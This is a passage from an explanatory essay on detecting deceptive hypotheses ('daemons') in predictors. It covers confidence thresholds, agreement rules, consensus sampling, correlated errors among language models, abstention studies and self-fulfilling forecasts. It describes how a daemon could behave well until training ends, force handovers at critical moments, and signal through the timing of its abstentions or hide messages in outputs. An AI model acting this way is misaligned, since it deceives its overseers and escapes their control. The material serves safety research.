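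Christiano objected more broadly that bridge rules are only one way such a prior can go wrong. The choice of programming language and the way the predictor reasons about its own existence as an observer also matter. He found the approach frightening because an attacker might exploit any remaining flaw, although the prior would only need to be good enough to keep ε/δ manageable. Kosoy thought most flaws would not help an attacker. A biased prior favours simulators from universes that fit the bias, and those simulators would tend to share the bias and aim at similar universes, so ε and δ would change by similar amounts.

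Christiano preferred a predictor that could reason as well as any attacker inside its hypotheses. If the attacker worked out which decisions mattered more and simulated only those, the predictor should also identify them and take more care over them. Kosoy did not understand the proposal and asked for a fuller explanation. Christiano thought that a predictor that couldn't match the attacker's reasoning would have other problems anyway.

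### When no hypothesis is exactly true

Both defences assume realizability, which Demski questioned in an exchange with Cohen beneath *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). Demski imagined a system that imitates a woman, Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter and many other things. No hypothesis predicts all her opinions, but an honest one happens to be right about flowers and a daemon about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a major part of Sally's life. The honest hypothesis loses so much weight that it drops out of the top set, leaving only daemons, which can act together without disagreement.

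Cohen replied that luck of this kind should affect both sides equally. For every honest hypothesis that is right about flowers, there should be a daemon that is too, and likewise for butter. The outcome would still depend on the relative weight of honest hypotheses and daemons. Cohen also expected an intelligent system to generate a new hypothesis that combined the two. Demski had not considered the first point and was unsure what to make of it. Demski saw no reason why, without a true hypothesis, the best honest one could not fall arbitrarily far down the ranking. Cohen conceded that a system that searches for hypotheses efficiently, without checking every reasonable one, might find the daemon's version and miss the honest one.

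A small error is enough to cause trouble. Suppose an investor sells 80 per cent of the time, the best honest hypothesis says 70 per cent, and a daemon says 80 per cent until it is ready to strike. After each query, the daemon's weight relative to the honest hypothesis is multiplied by 8/7 if the investor sells and by 2/3 if the investor holds. The average factor is

0.8 × 8/7 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.05.

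If the honest hypothesis were exactly true, this average could not exceed 1. If the two start with equal weight and α is 0.0001, the honest hypothesis drops out of the top set after about 360 queries on average, or about 3,600 rounds at one query every ten rounds.

Cohen thought realizability was at least plausible in theory for imitation, because a model of a person does not have to include the computer that runs the model. When Demski asked whether this meant the computer had no influence on the person, Cohen answered that it would not usually be among the most important influences. This answer is less reassuring if the person is a forecaster who reads the imitator's published forecasts before making new ones.

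Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, proved that the number of abstentions can be unlimited when even the best hypothesis is slightly wrong. If that hypothesis is wrong at most l times, then for some finite sets of hypotheses, any predictor that makes fewer than l mistakes can face a sequence on which it has to abstain forever. This can happen even with a single hypothesis. Whenever the predictor follows it, the outcome may be one of the l exceptions. Whenever the predictor abstains, the outcome may match the hypothesis, which uses up no exception. A predictor that eventually stops abstaining can therefore be wrong l times.

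Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, found that a predictor that only has to be approximately right can still learn without a perfect model, but that learning can be much slower even for simple problems.

Kosoy's later paper *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) weakens the assumption in a different way, by allowing a hypothesis to specify a set of possible outcomes. A hypothesis about a car, for example, can rule out motions that break the laws of physics without predicting whether the driver will accelerate. The predictor also outputs a set. It makes a mistake if the set leaves out the actual outcome or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out.

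This flexibility can lead to many more mistakes. With ordinary hypotheses, a predictor that never abstains makes at most about log₂ N mistakes while learning which of N hypotheses is true. With ambiguous ones, it may make N − 1. In Kosoy's example, each hypothesis rules out outcome 0 in just one of N situations. Seeing 0 in a situation eliminates only the hypothesis that ruled it out there, and seeing 1 eliminates nothing. For 1,024 hypotheses, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 1,023. The true hypothesis no longer has to predict everything, but it still has to be one of the hypotheses the predictor considers.

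### When the answer cannot wait

The margin rule assumes that replacing an answer with a query cannot make safe behaviour unsafe. Demski gave the counterexample of a self-driving car that hands control to a person just as it needs to swerve. A daemon could deliberately cause such a handover by disagreeing at that moment.

Cohen replied that a daemon would gain little from this if the car had learned to imitate a person taking over without warning. If that person would crash, an accurate imitator would crash too, whether or not it asked for help. To get better driving, developers could warn the person a few seconds before a possible query, so they could start driving in a simulator before taking control. A small team could do this for many cars. Cohen accepted that there would be false alarms but thought them manageable. Demski was not convinced that this procedure would be safe from a capable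 daemon.

The warning also has to come in time. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tested agents in CoinRun, a video game in which agents trained to collect a coin can learn to pursue something else. Asking for help consistently improved their performance. But when the agents used signals from their own internal state to decide when to ask, they asked only after making mistakes. Further tests suggested that their internal state did not represent the coin at all, so it probably could not have signalled in advance that they were about to miss it.

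A query can also go unanswered because too many systems ask at once. Suppose 10,000 copies of a trading system each make 100 decisions a day and query on one decision in a thousand. That is 1,000 queries a day, which a small team could handle if the queries were spread out. But the copies have the same hypotheses, so an unprecedented market event could make them all query in the same minute. If they stopped trading while they waited, buyers could disappear just when other investors needed to sell.

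Christiano raised this possibility as an open problem for Kosoy's rule. His earlier essay *human in counterfactual loop* describes how one person could oversee thousands of machines. Whenever a machine needs feedback, it consults the person with a very small probability, such as 0.001 per cent, and otherwise acts on a prediction of what the person would say. Even when it consults the person, the answer can arrive long after the decision. The two defences cannot save time this way, because they make a system ask when its hypotheses disagree about what the person would say.

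Kosoy suggested not deploying huge numbers of systems at first. Developers could start with a single AI project that would research how to organise the world, including how to solve this problem. That would help only if other developers also limited their deployments.

### Safe steps in an unsafe sequence

Hypotheses that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. For example, one cautious bank treasurer might make long-term loans and keep plenty of cash, while another might keep little cash but make only loans that the bank can quickly call in. A predictor that copied the first treasurer's loans and the second one's cash reserves would leave the bank unable to pay its depositors if many withdrew at once.

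For her margin rule, Kosoy assumes that a predictor without daemons avoids such combinations. Earlier in the discussion, she had suggested assuming instead that any dangerous strategy would take many extra bits to describe, even given a full description of the demonstrator. A simple mixture like that of the two treasurers might violate that assumption. The agreement rule has a stronger guarantee, because its theorems compare whole histories with those the demonstrator would have produced.

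Queries can also create dangerous sequences of actions. Suppose an AI is moving money between two accounts to cover a payment, and it abstains to ask a person after the withdrawal but before the deposit. The withdrawal is safe as part of the full transfer, and asking is safe before the transfer begins, but stopping in the middle could make the bank miss the payment.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent can learn safely in worlds where mistakes may be irreversible, while asking a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps. One of its examples is a doctor who oversees AI surgeons and is ready to take over in tricky situations. Without such a doctor, an AI surgeon that stopped mid-operation to ask for help could harm the patient by waiting.

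### Silence as a signal

If other people can see that a predictor has abstained, they can learn something from its silence. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a bank run happens on 2 per cent of days, that a public predictor is silent on 20 per cent of days, and that 90 per cent of runs fall on those silent days. The risk of a run on a silent day is

0.02 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 0.09,

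or 9 per cent. On the other days it is only 0.25 per cent. Depositors who notice the pattern will treat silence as a warning, and their withdrawals may start a run.

Suppose also that on silent days, the true risk rises by half a percentage point for each point by which the depositors' estimate exceeds 2 per cent. An estimate of 9 per cent then raises the risk to 12.5 per cent. If depositors keep revising their estimate to match, it settles at 16 per cent. Silence has then acted as a self-fulfilling warning, even though the predictor published no forecast.

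This also affects what the predictor learns. It would observe runs on 16 per cent of the days when it withholds a forecast, and might mistake this for the risk the bank would face if the predictor had no influence on depositors. Withholding forecasts was supposed to reveal that risk.

Demski's main worry about the agreement rule was that daemons could exploit the same effect, sending signals to the outside world by choosing when queries happen. Cohen replied that a daemon loses its influence after triggering one query, because it has to make a wrong prediction to do so. Choosing one round out of a million conveys only about 20 bits, which Cohen did not think was dangerous. Several daemons could work together to send a longer message, but any other daemon could disrupt it.

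Twenty bits may be too few to explain a plan to someone, but a single bit might be enough to start a bank run. A daemon that wanted a bank to fail could wait for a tense day and force the predictor to withhold its usual reassuring forecast.

The predictor can make its silence less informative by also abstaining at random. Cohen suggested adding a one-in-a-million chance of a query to every round, but this would barely change the 9 per cent risk on a silent day in the illustration. If the predictor instead withheld a random half of the forecasts it would have published, it would be silent on 60 per cent of days. The risk on a silent day would then be about 3.2 per cent before depositors reacted, but the public would lose half of the forecasts.

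Private queries can avoid this problem. If a human forecaster fills in when the predictor abstains, and the forecast looks the same as the others, depositors won't react to the abstention because they can't tell it happened, unless a delay reveals it.

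## Measuring confidence and agreement in neural networks

Confidence thresholds and agreement rules both assume a predictor that keeps a list of hypotheses and a weight for each, which a neural network does not have. Training adjusts a single network until it fits the data and leaves no record of other networks that would have fitted equally well. Developers therefore need a substitute for the weighted list to apply either defence.

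### One network in place of many hypotheses

In the discussion beneath *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger first thought that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained network as a perfect Bayesian. Another participant explained that Bayesian updating represented the training process, which selects among models that may be daemons. Hubinger accepted this, but doubted that real training works that way. In his view, gradient descent is closer to a search that favours simple networks and returns only the most likely one. If that network is a daemon, there is no honest model left to compare it with.

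Following only the most likely hypothesis also weakens the guarantees. Cohen noted that such a predictor may have to be wrong once for every hypothesis that starts out more probable than the true one, while a predictor that weighs all its hypotheses together makes far fewer mistakes.

Hubinger expected developers to keep using gradient descent however much computing power they had, because full Bayesian updating requires so much computation. Cohen replied that human-level science requires comparing many hypotheses and designing experiments to separate them, so a capable system would have to do the same. Hubinger answered that evolution produced people who do science without doing any itself, and that gradient descent might likewise produce a network that weighs hypotheses internally. Even then, developers would have to find the weights the network gives to those hypotheses before they could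 apply either defence.

Kosoy thought the contrast between gradient descent and Bayesian updating was overstated. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian updating, in the sense that it learns from a reasonable number of examples across a rich set of possible worlds. Hubinger partly agreed, but said such an approximation would not necessarily provide error bounds or a list of the leading hypotheses.

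### Kosoy's substitutes

Kosoy's first suggestion was to train a population of networks from different random starting points, or with noise added to the training, and see how well they agree. Hubinger replied that networks trained by the same process tend to behave very similarly, and that the differences shrink as networks get larger. Another commenter expected a population to share odd errors, but still thought it safer than a single network. Cohen agreed about the shared errors and said he claimed to have solved the problem only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

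She also suggested measuring confidence with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of possible outputs for every input. An extremely wide network with random weights behaves like one. Developers can use the training data to calculate an average prediction for a new input and a variance around it, and the predictor can abstain when the variance is high. Hubinger raised no objection and added the idea to his reading list. But in the standard version, the variance depends only on the inputs in the training data, not the outcomes. It can show that a question is unfamiliar, but it would miss a conflict between two explanations of familiar data.

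A third idea was to train a second network that fits the same data but makes the opposite prediction. If this takes much longer or needs much larger weights, the data strongly support the original prediction. The drawback is that developers need an extra training run for every prediction they want to check.

Kosoy and Hubinger argued longest about a fourth proposal, which was to train a network to abstain by letting it practise in synthetic worlds. The developers generate these worlds from a simplicity prior, so they know the true probability qᵢ of each outcome. If the network abstains, its reward is zero. If it predicts probabilities pᵢ, its reward is

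1 − (1 − u) × maxᵢ (pᵢ + v)/(qᵢ + v),

where u and v are constants between 0 and 1. Suppose u is 0.1 and v is 0.01. A perfect forecast earns 0.1, but giving a 50 per cent chance to an outcome whose true probability is 10 per cent costs about 3.2. The network should therefore abstain if it sees more than about a 3 per cent chance of making that mistake. Kosoy said the formula was probably not quite right but pointed in a promising direction.

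Hubinger objected that a network trained on this reward might not pursue it. A daemon could earn the reward throughout training and wait for a sign that training was over. His example was the factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Developers who cannot factor the number cannot stage this event during training to test how the network responds.

Kosoy answered that her network would train only on invented worlds and have no contact with the real one. If the real world comes from the same prior as the invented ones, the network could not distinguish training from use. Testing it in n invented worlds would then reduce its chance of failure to the order of 1/n. Hubinger thought that no competitive system could be kept so isolated, since any text from the internet would reveal roughly what year it was.

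Kosoy replied that learning when to abstain does not require knowledge of the real world. A daemon that makes a false prediction at a critical moment has the information that the prediction is false, so that information must be somewhere in the system containing the daemon. An equally capable system could use it to abstain. Hubinger countered that training finds simple goals more easily than complicated ones, and that almost any simple goal can lead a network to behave well in training for strategic reasons. Kosoy pointed out that her reward was simple too.

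Hubinger eventually agreed that the problem was Kosoy's assumption that the real world comes from the same prior, and said he would seriously question whether it held in practice. His doubt is reasonable, because the 1/n limit is an average over all the invented worlds, and a predictor can meet it while failing every time in one particular world. To rule this out for a real world with prior weight w, developers would need more than about 1/w training worlds. If w were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, no practical amount of training would be enough.

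### Whether language models know when to abstain

One network can instead judge its own confidence, which takes less computation. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog without stating the dog's weight, on which the dose depends. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. A language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time.

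None of the 20 models abstained reliably. Increasing the size of a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference to abstention. Models trained to reason step by step were worse at abstaining, doing so 24 per cent less on average than the models they were built from. Giving one reasoning model more time to reason made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Reasoning models often included statements of uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

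The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old, but later studies found similar problems. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models abstained less well than the versions without reasoning training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions. The models abstained 41.3 per cent of the time when an instruction referred to an object that was not there, but only 2.6 per cent of the time when it could refer to more than one object. Higher reasoning settings reduced abstention across the GPT 5.4 family. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), three models that take text and images answered more than 80 per cent of unanswerable questions incorrectly, although a strongly worded instruction to abstain helped considerably.

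Models can detect that information is missing and still fail to act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable, but often do not report this. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and abstention separately. The tested models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions with missing information. After ordinary reinforcement learning on such questions, one Qwen model detected the gap 77.8 per cent of the time but abstained only 63.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it was not. Models trained this way abstained almost every time they detected missing information.

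Rewards can also teach abstention. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and an intermediate value c for abstaining. An attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds c, so c acts as a confidence threshold. Under standard reinforcement learning, a small network in a maze task where c was 0.3 or more soon took the safe option every time instead of trying to reach the goal. Once a network almost always abstains, standard training does almost nothing to make it attempt the task again.

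Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)).

The first term falls steeply as success becomes rare, which keeps the network attempting answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73 per cent of the problems. On two small Qwen models, the method gave more correct answers and fewer errors than training a model to state its confidence and then applying an explicit threshold.

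An explicit threshold depends on accurate probabilities. If a model's forecasts of 90 per cent come true only 80 per cent of the time, a threshold of 0.9 lets through predictions it was meant to stop. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, the models' probabilities differed from how often the events happened by 8 to 15 percentage points, and all three models overestimated the chance of "yes". Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.161 and 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the site's human community. After Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, their scores rose to between 0.212 and 0.248, barely better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50 per cent. Newer models may do better.

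All these studies concern networks that lack knowledge but are not deceptive. Better calibration would not protect against a daemon that controlled a network's answers, because the daemon could also control the network's reported confidence. To detect a daemon, developers need something to compare the network with.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare several separate models. They were concerned about harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image or a planted flaw in a long program. Their algorithm takes k models, of which at least s are supposed to be safe, without knowing which ones. It then works as follows:

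1. It picks a model at random and samples an answer from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models would have given that answer.
3. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it rejects the answer, it starts again. After R rejections, it abstains.

In each round, the chance of giving a particular answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it. If s and R are both 1, this is the agreement rule from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, with models in place of hypotheses.

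A higher s prevents a single bad model from blocking every answer. Suppose three models write a bank's public forecast, and one of them contains a daemon that wants to start a panic:

| Model | Calm | Warning | Panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First honest model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second honest model | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model with a daemon | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest probability (s = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the two lowest (s = 2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

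With s = 1, the algorithm always abstains. With s = 2, it never publishes the panic forecast, and it publishes one of the others with probability 0.4 in each round. It abstains 60 per cent of the time if R is 1, but 0.6 per cent if R is 10.

The algorithm guarantees that the probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the s safest models. In a single round, the chance of each harmful answer is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average across the s safest models. Over R rounds, the chance grows by a factor of at most R. For example, if two of the three models each have a one in a thousand chance of producing something harmful and R is 10, the combined system has at most a 1 per cent chance. The guarantee holds for any definition of harm, so users don't have to specify one.

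Kalai and colleagues also show that the unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information in each answer, or about 3.5 bits if R is 10. This is enough to influence a choice between a few acceptable answers, and these bits can add up over many prompts.

The safety guarantee holds even if the safe models' answers don't overlap, but the algorithm would then abstain constantly. How often it answers depends on the overlap, which is the lowest probability any safe model gives each answer, added up over all answers. In the bank example the overlap is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, or about 35 per cent after ten rounds. This kind of limit requires most of the models to be safe.

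Models overlap very little on long texts. Suppose two honest models each choose evenly among four ways of writing every sentence, and share two of the four. Their overlap is one half for one sentence but only about one in a million for twenty, so the algorithm would almost never accept a page of text, even if both models' pages had the same meaning. Short answers, such as a yes or no or a single probability, are much more suitable. Kalai and colleagues regard the low overlap between ordinary language models as a crucial limitation.

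A small test of consensus sampling generated images from 30 prompts, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Consensus sampling never produced an image with a hidden number, whereas choosing a source at random would have done so a third of the time. Its abstention rate fell from 37 per cent with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12 per cent. The attack was also deliberately easy to catch, because the unsafe source assigned a probability of one to its own image and zero to any other.

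A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), presents an algorithm that abstains less often. When the rounds run out, the algorithm has a 50% chance of returning one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. This makes the system more useful, but makes abstention a less reliable sign that the models disagree.

Consensus sampling can also fail if one problem affects too many models at once. An attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger for bad behaviour in more than k − s of the models, which is difficult if different companies trained them. But Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) work on many models regardless of who trained them.

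### Shared errors

Comparing models helps only if they do not all make the same mistake. Suppose five models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that half the time they share a single judgement, which is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. The probability that all five are wrong becomes

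0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. Each model is as accurate as before, but joint errors are 5,000 times as common. Using a hundred such models instead of five would leave the figure at 5 per cent.

Correlated errors are mistakes that models share more often than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers of more than 350 models for such errors. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did accurate models, even those from different companies.

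Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how far agreement exceeded the level expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When language models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

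Recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. On one dataset, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, slightly above the 0.5 in the invented example of five models that share half their judgements. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

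Hossain and colleagues convert correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges built from weaker open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much statistical evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier models provided only as much as 1.4 independent judges. These numbers do not predict how accurate the judges' majority vote will be. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used a different calculation and found that 17 models that take images and text were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

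Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 between the three models on the Metaculus forecasting questions, and cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models' figure probably overstates how much they have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which includes luck. Two forecasters who always gave a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

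These measurements support Hubinger's doubts about populations of networks. Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second version to a group of judges provided little extra evidence. Both versions started from the same base model, so the experiment does not test networks trained separately from scratch.

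Running the same model several times is an even weaker check. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model judged what their teammates believed. A single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11 per cent of the beliefs. All three copies misread the same teammate in 9 per cent of cases, compared with the 0.15 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The three copies were equivalent to 1.11 independent observers. The weaker GPT-5.4-mini made more errors, but its three copies were equivalent to 1.64 independent observers.

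*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain why repetition adds so little. It tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around that model's average, so asking many times removed the random variation. But the average itself was often wrong, so a model's answers could be consistent without being right. Different models' averages also tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.83 between their errors, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

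The correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and any two are wrong together 5.5 per cent of the time. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.5, but all three could be wrong together in anywhere from 1 to 5.5 per cent of cases, depending on whether different pairs make their shared errors on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine this rate in general. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems to see how much this matters. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Because 17 is a small number of problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

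Correlated errors harm majority voting more than they harm a rule that requires every model to agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so a system that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6 per cent of questions, though it would have abstained on many that the best model could answer.

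Developers can reduce the overlap in errors by mixing different kinds of models. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models shared few errors with open-weight models. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. In a majority vote, however, the mixed group was slightly less accurate (91.5 per cent) than GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3 per cent). An agreement rule would also abstain more often with the mixed group, because the weaker models would disagree with correct answers.

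Developers can also measure joint failures directly by giving all their models questions with known answers. This works well for common failures, but rare ones require many more questions. To be 95 per cent confident that five models are all wrong less than once in 100,000 cases, developers would need to see no joint errors on about 300,000 representative questions.

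## Self-fulfilling predictions that pass both tests

A confidence threshold makes a predictor abstain when the evidence for its forecast is weak, and a model-agreement test makes it abstain when plausible models disagree. An honest self-fulfilling forecast triggers neither defence, because the evidence for it is strong and plausible models agree on it.

Suppose a predictor publishes a 95 per cent chance that a bank will fail, and depositors' reaction makes the true risk 95 per cent. If this happens with a hundred banks, about 95 will fail, so the predictor's confidence is justified. Another model trained on the same outcomes will also predict about 95 per cent, as will a model that accounts perfectly for how depositors respond to this forecast. The predictor is confident and the models agree, so neither rule makes it abstain. Because it publishes every forecast, the outcomes don't show how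 many of the banks would have survived if it had published nothing.

More thorough statistical checks on the data do not help, because a predictor can learn to pass a wide range of them however people respond to its forecasts. Perdomo proved this in 2025, even for responses that jump at some threshold. Each check compares the real outcomes with simulated ones drawn from the published probabilities. After n rounds of learning, the remaining discrepancy between them is roughly proportional to 1/√n. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because a public forecast can defeat itself.

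### The gap in the safety assumption

In her margin rule, Kosoy assumes that a predictor without daemons is safe. She proves that whenever the rule lets an answer through because of its margin, the honest hypotheses alone would have produced the same answer. The rule therefore also lets through a ruinous forecast if the honest hypotheses would produce it.

Kosoy had already described a predictor of this kind in her comment on Maxwell's essay. None of the hypotheses in her A/B model is an agent, yet the predictor causes outcome A to stop occurring.

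Better hypotheses would not solve this problem. Suppose the predictor can announce only "fail" or "survive", and whichever it announces comes true. Every accurate hypothesis then predicts whatever outcome is announced. The margin rule needs a single prediction from each hypothesis, but here the prediction depends on the answer the rule is supposed to choose. Every accurate hypothesis would support either answer once it was announced, so something other than the rule has to decide between them.

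The assumption is more reasonable for imitation than for public forecasts. An honest model of a careful person predicts what that person would do, so acting on it should be about as safe as letting the person act. An honest public forecast only has to be accurate once people have read it. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* argued that in cases like self-fulfilling prophecies, hidden agents are a sign that developers have not correctly specified what they want, rather than the real problem. In the bank's case, the developers specified accuracy as the goal, and the forecast met it.

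### A bank with three correct forecasts

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Depositors ignore any published risk of up to 30 per cent, and the bank then fails with probability 5 per cent. A published risk of 70 per cent or more starts a full panic, and the bank fails with probability 95 per cent. In between, the true risk rises in a straight line:

r(q) = 0.05 + 2.25(q − 0.3).

Three forecasts are correct once published:

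| Published risk | True risk | Likelier outcome | Passes a threshold of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Survival, 95% | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | Neither | No |
| 95% | 95% | Failure, 95% | Yes |

A threshold of 0.9 on the likelier outcome removes only the middle forecast, and the calm and ruinous forecasts both pass by the same margin.

Repeated retraining would have moved away from the middle forecast anyway, as in the earlier example of nervous depositors.

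The threshold is more useful before the predictor has settled on a forecast. Suppose its training data come from a crisis in which 75 per cent of banks failed. The threshold stops it from publishing a 75 per cent forecast, which would cause a panic. If the risk without a forecast is 5 per cent, its estimate will gradually fall as it observes what happens to banks, until it can publish the calm forecast. But if 92 per cent of banks failed in the crisis, the first forecast passes the threshold, and the panic it causes confirms it.

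Passing the tests could also make a forecast more influential. King and Mertens point out that a prediction can fulfil itself only if someone treats it as credible, and that people may do so because the predictor has a good reputation or because others are relying on it. Depositors who know that the predictor publishes only when it is very confident and several models agree may react more strongly to its forecast than to an untested one.

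### Agreement as a choice between correct forecasts

Demski observed in the discussion of Maxwell's essay that if a system makes its predictions into fixed points, someone has to deal with which one it picks, "if only by random selection". An agreement rule can affect that choice.

Suppose five models each have to propose a forecast for the bank, and each picks one of the two extremes independently and with equal probability. All five propose the ruinous forecast with probability

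(1/2)⁵ = 1/32,

or about 3 per cent. They all propose the calm one equally often. In the other 30 cases out of 32 they disagree, and the predictor abstains. A single model would have published the ruinous forecast half the time.

The protection comes entirely from abstaining. When the five models agree, the forecast they publish is as likely to start a panic as to prevent one. If they choose afresh every month, they will first agree after 16 months on average.

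If the models share a tendency, requiring agreement amplifies it. Suppose each model picks the calm forecast 90 per cent of the time. They all pick it in 59 per cent of cases, and all pick the ruinous one in only 1 case in 100,000. If each model instead picks the ruinous forecast 90 per cent of the time, these figures are reversed.

Shared training can remove the protection. If all five models always make the same choice, they publish the ruinous forecast half the time, as a single model would. If they make a common choice half the time and choose independently otherwise, as in the earlier example of shared errors, the probability is about 27 per cent.

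The calculation assumes that each model proposes its own forecast. If developers instead show the models the 95 per cent forecast and ask whether it will be correct once published, five accurate and independent models will all confirm it, and they would confirm the 5 per cent forecast too. Agreement offers some protection only when the models have to choose between correct forecasts, because accurate models agree about how the bank's depositors would respond to each forecast and can disagree only about which one to publish.

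### What scoring rules reward

The way developers score forecasts can give otherwise independent models a common tendency. Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped the assumption and asked whether honest forecasts still score best. One of their examples is a bank whose fixed points are 10, 60 and 90 per cent.

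Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a correct forecast of q has an expected score of q(1 − q), which is highest at 50 per cent. The best-scoring fixed point for a yes-or-no question is therefore always the one with the lowest or highest probability. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this holds for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one under which the honest forecast has a better expected score than any other when forecasts don't affect the outcome.

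In the illustration above, the middle forecast scores 0.25 and the two extremes tie at 0.0475, but a small change would break the tie. If a full panic made the bank fail 97 per cent of the time, a forecast of 97 per cent would score about 0.029 and beat the low forecast. Five models optimised for the best score would then all forecast 97 per cent, even if five companies had trained them separately.

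As in the earlier bank and coin examples, the best-scoring forecast need not be correct. It is correct here only because the response curve is flat around 5 and 95 per cent.

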